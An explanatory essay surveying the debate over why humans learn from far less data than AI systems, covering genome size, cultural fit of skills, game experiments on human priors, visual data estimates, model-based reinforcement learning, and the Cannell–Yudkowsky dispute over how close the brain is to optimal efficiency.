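Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, believes the brain runs a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections and runs on about 100 million similar units. There are dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, but they contradict each other, and none has led to a practically useful simulation.

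Byrnes also stresses that people invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design. An ordinary person can get much better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without any research project or genetic change.

He expects machines with such an algorithm to need very little computation. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP, so this comes to about 2e22 FLOP, or a fiftieth of Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a human lifetime of learning.

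The guess depends heavily on how much computation the brain does. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end graphics card could *run* an already trained human-level AI. He considered 1e14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound on what it would need, close to the 8.3e13 that a good gaming card could then do. That gaming card would take almost eight years to do 2e22 FLOP. A reader objected that graphics cards reach such speeds only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, so a card that imitated it might run much more slowly than its official speed.

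Byrnes has since said that he expects such low requirements mostly because of his estimate of the brain's computation, not because of sample efficiency. He also accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with all of a self-driving company's data, but he thinks machines would also do worse in a fair comparison. He says that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by thirty hours of driving practice. He infers this from companies' choice of a much more laborious approach, not from an experiment, and companies might have other reasons for that choice, such as the size of the computer that fits in a car.

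The brain proves that human-level learning is possible with the brain's resources. The learning algorithm could explain this, or what people inherit along with it could. To support the first explanation, Patel and Byrnes both argue that the genome is too small to pass on very much.

### How much a genome can pass on

A common reply to comparisons like Patel's is that evolution was our pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome is 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome is smaller than he says, which strengthens his argument. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts it at about 3.2 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each is at most 0.8 gigabytes. The protein-coding part would be only 8 to 16 megabytes of that, although some of the rest controls when and where genes are active. Davidson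 and Houlden's upper estimate for the genome is lower still, at 1e9 bits, or about 0.125 gigabytes.

The genome is far too small to hold a full list of the brain's connections. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so specifying the neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. For 100 trillion synapses, that is 3.6e15 bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a ratio of at least a million. So Patel is right that people can't inherit anything like a copy of a trained network.

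Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, because animals inherit compressed instructions for wiring their brains, which let them learn very rapidly. The instructions can be short because a rule such as "connect each cell in this layer to its nearest neighbours in the next" takes the same amount of DNA for a thousand cells as for a billion.

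Simulations show that such compression can work. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) describes small artificial "genomes" that a program expands into the starting weights of a much larger network, which then performs well without further training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks built this way did as well on two test tasks as networks trained directly, even though their weights were far more compressible. Building a working network can therefore take much less information than its number of weights suggests. But these tasks are much simpler than language or algebra, so the simulations don't show how strong a prior could fit in 0.8 gigabytes.

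The genome can also pass on settings for learning, such as how quickly connections change, and it can determine what the brain finds rewarding. Patel thinks evolution found these rather than a pretrained network. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone develops the idea of innate rewards in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, building on a theory by Byrnes. In this theory, a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out almost blank. A mostly hard-wired steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem directs what it learns by producing rewards. People find it rewarding to play, explore and pay attention to faces and voices. Squirrels have a similar learning subsystem, but they learn to bury nuts because their rewards are different.

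Songbirds show how an innate reward can guide the learning of something new. A young bird memorises the song of an older one and practises it thousands of times. Dopamine neurons in its brain respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. The bird is born with a tendency to copy a song but has to learn the song itself from its tutor. Some anatomical evidence also supports the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests that much of what evolution added is in the steering subsystem. Marblestone admits that the theory's details are far from confirmed.

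Innate rewards could help people learn skills that no ancestor had. A child who enjoys exploring and copying skilled adults will learn more from a mathematics lesson than one who doesn't, and genes for these preferences needn't take up much of the genome. The size of the genome therefore limits how complicated our inheritance can be, but we can't infer from it how much of that inheritance's value lies in a learning algorithm and how much in priors and rewards.

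### Whether recent skills are free of helpful priors

Sutskever's second step also omits another source of helpful priors. People invented writing, arithmetic and programming and kept the versions they could learn, so these skills may suit the brain even though it didn't evolve for them.

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules for writing numbers, and each example eliminates half of the remaining rules. An ideal learner with no preference among the rules needs ten examples to find the right one. A learner that considers only four rules needs just two examples if the right rule is among the four, and otherwise never finds it. If the right rule were chosen at random, it would be among the four only once in 256 times. But suppose that everyone considers only the same four rules, and each generation learns its number system from the one before.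 Only those four rules can survive, so people would always need just two examples. That is a fifth as many as a machine without preferences would need, even if both used the same algorithm and selection had never acted on number systems.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call their theory of how this works in the brain *neuronal recycling*. According to *A cultural side effect*, a 2014 paper on reading, skills such as reading and mathematics are too new to have circuits of their own, so a learner has to use existing circuits that are close enough to what the skill requires and flexible enough to change. Reading, for instance, takes over part of the visual system. According to *From Action to Cognition*, a 2021 review, faces produce about equal activity on both sides of the relevant brain region in people who can't read. In people who can, the response is stronger on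 the right, because reading has gradually taken over areas on the left that respond to faces.

Something similar may be true of arithmetic. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* (2020), a study of monkeys that had never learned to read, mentions the hypothesis that all primates inherit a sense of approximate number. This sense may support exact arithmetic in people, and it may have influenced which number symbols they invented. People tend to overestimate the results of addition and underestimate those of subtraction. *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* (2019) describes evidence that adding shifts people's responses to the right and subtracting shifts them to the left, and that both use a brain network that also tracks space during eye movements.

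The broad version of the recycling theory is hard to test. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* recounts that a referee asked for examples of inventions that don't depend on recycling, and replies that there can't be any, because every invention has to use brain areas that first served something else. The narrower version makes a testable prediction, that people and cultures should differ only within limits in how they learn an invention and which brain areas they use for it. The paper says this largely holds for writing and arithmetic, but that many other skills remain to be studied. Even where the prediction holds, knowing which brain area people use doesn't show how much faster they learn because of it.

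The evidence of cultural fit is more direct for language. The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that languages adapted to the brain. *Constructing a Consensus on Language Evolution*, a 2019 review, lists the constraints they have in mind, including the thoughts people want to express, their senses, movements and memory, and the needs of conversation. In an experiment reported in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* (Arnon and Kirby, 2024), volunteers copied meaningless sequences that earlier volunteers had produced. As the sequences passed from person to person, they developed recurring parts whose frequencies followed a pattern typical of real languages. Both the recurring parts and the frequency pattern make a language easier to learn, although nobody designed them.

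Language is also old enough for natural selection to have acted on it. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) argues that culture and genes probably shaped each other. *Cultural recycling of neural substrates during language evolution and development* (Trettenbrein, 2015) argues that it is premature to reject the older idea that people are born with a universal grammar. On either account, children have a helpful prior for language. Sutskever at first listed language with mathematics and coding as skills that evolution probably doesn't explain, but he then sensibly put more weight on the other two.

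Programming is recent, but programming languages may fit the brain especially well because people designed them. A processor carries out instructions made of ones and zeros, which hardly anyone can read, so programmers created languages with English words, formulas like those of school algebra and names for stored values. A language that few people could learn would have few users. A student who learns one of these languages in a few weeks is learning something that other people made easy for people to learn.

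### Replies on Sutskever's side

People can fit culture to the way they learn only up to a point. They choose how to write mathematics and can prefer questions that suit them, but they can't choose which statements about prime numbers are true. Mathematicians still manage to learn the answers, even though these often don't suit the way people learn.

Cultural fit should also help language models somewhat, because they learn from text that people wrote for each other. A model trained on trillions of tokens has processed far more human notation than any person has, so it should have acquired many of the preferences that make this notation easy. If Patel is right that such a model still needs much more data than a person for each new skill, cultural fit doesn't explain the whole difference.

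Sutskever could also accept that people have helpful priors and point out how general these must be. Reading, algebra, programming and operating a robot have little in common, so whatever people inherit that helps with all of them has to be useful for almost any task. It also has to fit into less than a gigabyte. If engineers discovered something so small and so general, they could build it into a machine whether it was a prior, a reward or a learning algorithm. This would be enough to support Sutskever's practical claim that some principle of machine learning is left to find, but not the claim that people's advantage lies in the learning algorithm itself.

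But this reply covers only what people inherit. A twenty-year-old who learns to program has also had twenty years to learn a prior, and her brain has about 100 trillion synapses to store it in.

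## The view that priors and experience explain the gap

Twenty years of earlier learning, together with whatever people inherit, might account for most of the gap between machines and brains. Samuel Knoche argues this in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by early June 2026. He thinks most comparisons are unfair to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, because they compare a person with years of experience, such as a learner driver, to a network that starts from random connections and has to learn what objects and surfaces are while it learns the task.

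Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager has had, even counting her first sixteen years. This is roughly right for Tesla but too high for Waymo's real driving. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. By Knoche's figures, Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million by themselves. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 3,600 times the teenager's waking life, and Waymo's is about 70 times. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. We can't tell from either company's total whether fewer miles would have been enough.

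Knoche also responds to Byrnes, who doubts that any known general algorithm could learn to drive the way a teenager does. Knoche sees about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is less experience than a teenager has had in her life. But the program would need over 1,000 times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla, which Knoche thinks is a major reason companies don't build such a system. Nobody has tested his guess, and he accepts that a few ideas are still missing.

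Language models provide some support for his view, because they can learn quickly once they have a rich prior. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example. This doesn't answer Patel's complaint that companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a trained model one more skill, since a new notation is much less to learn than a skill of that kind. The best evidence about priors comes from experiments on people.

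### A video game without the usual cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed people's usual cues from a game and measured how much longer they took to finish it. The player moves a small figure across platforms and up ladders to fetch a key and open a door, while avoiding a pink monster and spikes. Touching either one sends the player back to the start. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version. Apart from the changed ladders, the disguises below left the underlying game the same.

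| What the researchers changed | Average time | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Textures filled the empty space, so it looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 | 7,031 |
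| Pictures had misleading meanings, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textures filled the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks covered the platforms and hid the real objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues were missing at once | about 20 minutes | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the screen so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

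People evidently used the pictures to guess the goal. Nearly everyone who could recognise the key fetched it before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were coloured blocks. In the hardest version people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Those who gave up were probably slower than the rest, so the average of 20 minutes may be too low.

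The disguises might simply have made the games harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program on a smaller game with similar disguises. They used a smaller game because no program could solve the large one, and they rewarded the program for curiosity as well as for winning. Hiding the objects' meanings, adding decoys or filling the empty space made no significant difference. But the program needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its type of network has a built-in prior that things that look alike behave alike.

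The smaller game also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap these priors explain. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the program needed about 4 million in both cases. The disguise cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the large game, they would have needed about 33,000 key presses, and the program would still have needed about 120 times as many.

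But the remaining factor of 120 doesn't measure the brain's learning algorithm. As Knoche points out, people in the hardest version still had practised eyes and hands, and still knew that things fall and objects persist. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. They give no figures for it. The program was also an early one, and its average covers only the runs that succeeded.

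Strong priors can also make people do worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal and ended the game without exploring. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### A program with human-like concepts

If people learn games quickly because of their priors, a machine with similar priors should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built such a machine, called EMPA. (Reinforcement learning is learning from reward.) EMPA begins with general concepts of objects, physical contact, agents and goals, and then has to discover the rules of each game:

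1. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see.
2. It considers possible rulebooks, which state how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. All rulebooks start out equally probable, and EMPA updates them by Bayes' rule as it plays.
3. It explores by bringing together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.
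4. It plans by simulating possible moves under the most probable rulebook.

There are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rulebooks for games with ten kinds of object. A learner that starts with no preference among them needs about 125 bits of evidence to single one out, since log₂(3.6 × 10³⁷) ≈ 125. One collision between two objects can rule out a large share of the rulebooks, so a few hundred moves can be enough.

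The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object appeared as a coloured square, so nothing looked like a key or a monster. Each learner's score was the share of a game's levels it completed, multiplied by the number of levels it completed per step. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it outscored them on about two-thirds of the 90. A standard deep-learning program that started without EMPA's built-in concepts was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

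Readers of Knoche's essay disagreed about whether this helps his case. One argued that much of people's efficiency must come from their priors, since an ordinary learning algorithm with good priors can match people. Another replied that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system, so it provides no evidence about the gap between deep learning and people. Both have a point. EMPA shows that learning these games at human speed doesn't require an undiscovered algorithm. But it differs from the deep-learning program in its algorithm as well as its prior, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the prior. EMPA failed badly on many games when the researchers kept its rulebooks but replaced its exploration method with mostly random moves.

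It is also unclear whether EMPA's prior is comparable to people's. Its rulebooks use the same description language in which programmers wrote the games, so the rules it considered were almost exactly the kind the games used, an advantage people didn't have. If EMPA's prior was the better one, people who matched its speed may have had the better learning algorithm. But EMPA didn't know that most games have only one way to win, and it sometimes kept exploring after it had found one. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work as well where the world fits the program's concepts less closely. They also leave open whether a machine could learn such concepts from experience, as Knoche's argument about deep learning requires.

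### Artificially evolved starting networks

The EMPA team wrote a prior by hand, but engineers can also try to evolve one, as Midler and Vazquez (2026) did in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They briefly trained each network in a population with backpropagation and selected the three that performed best afterwards. The next generation inherited the weights that these three had before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well, but offspring did not directly inherit anything their parents had learned.

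One of their tasks was to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. Without training, the networks were no better at this after 4,000 generations of evolution than before. But they learned it in 148 passes through the training data, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved. Both kinds of network saw the same facts, so evolution improved compute efficiency rather than sample efficiency.

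The improvement also took a lot of computation. With 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes for each network, evolution used 40 million passes to save each later network about 1,450. About 28,000 networks would have to use the result before the passes saved matched the passes used. In a species, far more learners than that can benefit.

The journal eLife published this as a preprint with reviews and describes the evidence as incomplete. One reviewer found it implausible that evolution would pass on a full set of weights, and asked for a comparison with networks that alternate brief training and random changes, to see whether selection contributed anything. Another wrote that earlier researchers had discovered essentially the same method. For the question of human learning, the main weakness is that the networks evolved on the same task they later learned. Humans did not evolve to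 play chess or write programs, so a relevant experiment would have to evolve networks on some tasks and test them on others, which Midler and Vazquez did not do.

### How much data reaches a child's eyes

The other half of the argument concerns experience. A twelve-year-old has met roughly 100 million words, far fewer than a language model, but she has also been looking at the world all her life. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much data this provides in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He assumed that a child's two optic nerves have 2 million fibres in total, that each carries 10 bytes per second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

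2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

He compared this with a text corpus of 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, the child receives about 57 times as much data.

Knoche thinks LeCun's figure for each fibre is about eight times too high. He relies on a 2006 estimate by Koch and colleagues, based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through about a million fibres. That is about 10 bits per second per fibre, whereas LeCun used 10 bytes, or 80 bits. This correction alone reduces LeCun's ratio from 57 to about 7.

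Knoche then makes several other changes. He counts a second eye as adding only 20%, because the two eyes see mostly the same things. He follows the child to age twelve, or about 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, and uses a larger modern corpus of 4 × 10¹³ tokens. He also counts only about 4 bits per token, since text is partly predictable:

- Child: 10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits
- Text: 4 × 10¹³ × 4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

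The ratio is now 15. If we count the 16 bits that a computer uses to store each token, it falls to about 4.

Such ratios are a poor measure of how much there is to learn from vision. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall every night receives millions of bits that teach her almost nothing, and Knoche's estimate doesn't correct for this. The comparison also depends heavily on the unit. Patel puts a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousand times less than the text that leading models process. At Knoche's rates, eighteen years of vision comes to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ bits. If that were equivalent to 100 billion tokens, each token would represent about 45,000 bits, and nobody knows how many of those bits a learner can use.

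### People born blind or deafblind

People who never receive this visual data provide a better test of whether it matters. In his comments on the essay, Byrnes points out that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people, but still enough for general intelligence. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on making networks learn more like people, makes the more cautious claim that although deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks, their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal.

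It is uncertain how much sensory data blindness removes. Byrnes thinks that vision provides over 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he hadn't checked this and says that people dispute how to calculate it. If he is right, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of Knoche's text corpus. But Knoche suggests that the other senses might double the total. In that case, blindness removes only half the data, and the blind child has still received about 15 times as much as the corpus contains.

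The objection refutes the claim that people become intelligent because so much data reaches their eyes, but it is weaker against the broader claim that early experience gives people a strong prior. A blind child can learn about objects, space, and cause and effect by touching things and moving around, and she learns a great deal from other people. She also inherits the same general priors as a sighted child. A blind person can't learn to drive an ordinary car, so years of seeing may still explain much of a teenager's progress in learning to drive.

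Byrnes also asks for consistency. Anyone who counts what children see should count the images and video in a model's training data as well.

The quality of experience could matter more than the quantity. Children can choose what to look at and ask about, whereas a model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* grants that a learner that always chose the most useful data could, in theory, close the entire gap, but argues that what children actually choose doesn't look very remarkable.

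### Practice in a learned simulation

Knoche accepts that priors and experience don't explain everything. He thinks the brain probably also uses *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a learner builds a simulation of the world and then plans and practises inside it. A typical system repeats four steps:

1. It acts in the real world and records what happens.
2. It trains a network, the world model, to predict what each action will lead to.
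3. It tries out many sequences of actions in the world model and estimates how much reward each would bring.
4. It changes its behaviour to favour the sequences that did best, and returns to the real world.

A *model-free* learner learns only from what actually happened, without simulation. Suppose a robot needs 10,000 throws to learn to hit a target, but only 100 to learn how a ball flies. A model-based robot could make 100 real throws and practise the other 9,900 in simulation. But if the simulation modelled the wind incorrectly, the robot would practise the wrong throw.

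Knoche's main example is Dreamer, a series of programs that learn in this way. DreamerV3 (2023) was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without demonstrations by people, a task that takes thousands of decisions in a row. Dreamer 4 (2025) found them without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised only inside that simulation, and did better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. When only 100 of those hours included the keys the players had pressed, the program still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of its actions. EfficientZero V2 also plans in a learned simulation, and it beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after two hours of play.

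Developers of language models mostly use model-free methods when they train with rewards. A reader of the essay objected that this may be sensible, since running code to see whether it works can take fewer resources and be more accurate than predicting the result. Knoche largely agrees and says that AI companies have concentrated on such tasks. He expects a learned simulation to matter more where real trials are slow or expensive, or where the answer is hard to check.

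Byrnes objects that practice inside a simulation is still practice. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, which he says took 40 million games. If someone showed that it needed only 100 games in the outside world to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He would say the same about a model that goes over its training text several times.

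Byrnes adds that people can't fit in that much extra practice. Someone who plays chess in his head or goes over yesterday's events mostly stops attending to his surroundings, so the replay takes the place of new experience. A person who imagined one game a minute for sixteen hours a day would take about 114 years to reach 40 million. Another reader asked whether the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real life. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible, but he didn't say why in that discussion.

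Whether the simulated games should count depends on the question. Sample efficiency is about real-world experience, so a program that learns from two hours of real play and a great deal of simulation is sample efficient. This matters to an engineer whose robot breaks after a hundred falls. But to judge whether the program learns as people do, or has an equally good learning algorithm, we have to count the simulated practice as well. If we do, Dreamer and EfficientZero V2 may have closed much less of the gap than it seems from their hours of real play.

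### The price in computation

If Knoche is right, gains in sample efficiency will mostly require more computation. Larger networks, learned simulations and repeated study of old data all use more computation on each real example. One method he describes, by Yang and colleagues (2025), finds pairs of related documents in a corpus, trains a model to write one from the other and then uses it to write new documents for pretraining. On tests of question answering, this produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced. The search, the extra model and the writing all took additional computation.

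Knoche therefore doubts Byrnes's expectation that a human-level AI could learn on a single consumer graphics card. He thinks training such an AI would probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best of these cards can provide.

Some methods save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules instead of text. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens from the web. Knoche expects such improvements to become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones. Byrnes expects someone to discover an algorithm that needs far less data and computation. A speed-up of 1.6 times is too small to be strong evidence against either prediction.

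## Whether the brain is near the best possible learner or far below it

Knoche and Byrnes disagree about what it would take for machines to learn as well as people, but neither tries to show how far machines could surpass them. Jacob Cannell concludes in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given 10 watts of power, a surface that has to stay cool and a lifetime of about 10 billion moments of experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds nearly the opposite view. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, quotes him as saying that the brain's software is not even 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum.

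### Cannell on energy, speed and circuits

Cannell's most detailed evidence concerns energy. Physics sets a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, that a computer must release for each bit of information it erases. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates the least power that ordinary electrical signalling would need to do what the brain does. He gets up to about 1 watt for carrying signals along the brain's wiring and 0.1 to 1 watt for the operations at its synapses. Since the brain uses about 10 watts, he puts it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size.

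A smaller brain would need less wiring but would have less surface to lose heat through. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power and without active cooling, would reach about 900 °C. He also thinks the brain's slowness makes sense, because a machine with a fixed amount of energy can run a small memory quickly or a large memory slowly, and a learner needs a large memory. He estimates that the brain's synapses can hold about 10¹⁵ bits, roughly as much as a person's senses take in over a lifetime.

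Cannell's evidence about circuits comes mainly from vision. People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise what is in a picture. Each step of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only a dozen to a hundred steps, which he considers close to the minimum. He adds that artificial networks trained on natural images develop detectors much like those in the first visual area of the cortex. He admits that strong claims about circuits are difficult to make, but he knows of no significant evidence that the brain's circuits are inefficient.

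These arguments are about how well a brain runs once it has learned. Even a brain with an excellent visual system could have needed a great deal of experience to build it. Cannell also considers only tasks that mattered in evolution, and grants there is a strong case that the brain's circuits are inefficient at more recent ones, such as multiplying large numbers. He leaves out the methods of thinking that people learn, such as the steps a scientist follows to find a new theory.

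### Why an energy-efficient brain could still learn badly

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil argues that Cannell's energy limits are far too high. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell uses about 1 electronvolt for a reliable bit, but physics allows a machine to recover most of the energy it used to hold the bit. Cannell also assumes that synapses have to multiply with noisy analogue signals, and that each multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts at 8-bit precision. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital multiplication of the same precision could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy.

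Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which, like brains and today's chips, lose the energy in each signal as heat. He accepted that he should have said so more consistently. Nobody knows whether computers that recover this energy will ever be practical, so his limits may still hold for any machine engineers can build soon.

Even if Cannell is right about energy, the brain could have a poor learning algorithm. Energy limits apply to each operation, but the algorithm determines which operations the brain performs and how much it learns from them. Suppose a chip uses the least energy that physics allows for every operation. One program on the chip estimates a coin's chance of heads from every toss, and another uses only every tenth toss. The second program needs ten times as many tosses to estimate the chance equally well, although it wastes no energy on any operation.

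Cannell calls his separate argument for the brain's software "softer and less quantitative" in the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. He supports it with his record of predictions, including an early one that larger neural networks would succeed. This record is some reason to trust his judgement about neural networks, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a different algorithm could do.

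### Cannell's evidence about learning from data

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell compares people with the best programs of about 2021 on three tasks. He thinks the programs had caught up in vision. One program did as well as trained people at naming what was in photographs after it had seen about 100 labelled examples of each category, though it went over them several times.

Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training, and that AlphaGo needed about 400,000 to reach the level of a human champion. He says its successor, AlphaZero, needed only 40,000, because it trained on 4 million positions in 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each. But those updates add up to 400 million positions. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is about 4 million games, 100 times as many as the professional plays, unless AlphaZero studied the same positions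 repeatedly. Cannell accepts that people learn more from each move they imagine, since they can imagine far fewer.

In language, he expects models to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people do to perform as well. He concludes that there is no evidence here that the brain learns inefficiently. That is fair, but all three comparisons measure the gap between machines and the brain, which doesn't limit how much better than the brain a learner could be.

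Cannell also offers a theoretical argument that does concern the best possible learner. A learner must spend some computation on every candidate explanation it considers, and each bit of data can rule out about half of them. From this he derives a rule that error falls as a power of the computation spent, and he argues that deep learning and the brain both follow it. But two learners can follow the same kind of rule and still differ greatly in efficiency. If one learner's error after n examples is 1/√n and another's is 10/√n, the second always needs 100 times as many examples to reach the same error.

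Cannell's remaining argument is that evolution and engineers have arrived at the same answer. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that evolution tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in distant branches of the animal kingdom, and that researchers then rediscovered them. He infers that a dramatically better approach probably doesn't exist, or is very hard to find.

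This is some evidence, but engineers did not search independently of the brain. Cannell himself describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain, and people who copy a design will end up with something like it. The similarity is also clearest in what the networks learn, such as edge detectors, and what they learn depends heavily on the images. Two algorithms could both learn edge detectors even if one needed a thousand times as many images. In a footnote, Cannell says he has found possible software improvements of "perhaps a few" factors of ten, but that machines would need much of that improvement just to reach powerful general intelligence.

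### Yudkowsky on the weakness of natural selection

Yudkowsky expects far more room because he thinks natural selection is a poor designer. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, supports this with a standard result from population genetics. If a new mutation gives its carriers an average of 1 + s times as many offspring as the rest of a population of N, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and spreading takes about

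2 ln(N)/s generations.

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 therefore disappears about 94% of the time. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations (2 × 13.1/0.03), or 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but a change that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. Yudkowsky says a few hundred thousand generations separate people from chimpanzees. If the number is 300,000, there was time for only about 340 such changes one after another.

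Selection also can't work towards a design that is useless until it is finished. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, always at the scale of molecules. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and then make the parts. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should be able to reach designs for minds that selection almost never reaches.

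He adds that selection showed no sign of running out of improvements. The brains of human ancestors grew at a steady or increasing rate, whereas growth should have slowed if each further gain in intelligence had been harder to find. But this is mainly evidence about brain size, which can increase for millions of years without any change in how synapses learn.

How much selection has improved the brain's learning algorithm depends largely on the algorithm's age. Yudkowsky stresses that general intelligence is recent. Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that neural networks have been evolving for half a billion years. Both can be right, because language and abstract thought may be new uses of old learning rules. Yudkowsky also observes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. If so, people probably inherited most of their learning algorithm from much older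 animals, and selection had far more than 340 steps to improve it. This weakens the argument from recency but not the argument from the wheel, since large animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve wheels without doing so.

### A test for improving on evolution

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) argue in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that anyone who proposes to improve an evolved design should first explain why natural selection hasn't already done so. They accept three kinds of explanation: conditions have changed, selection favored something other than what we want, or selection couldn't reach the improved design. They were writing about medical enhancement of people, but the same explanations can apply to learning algorithms.

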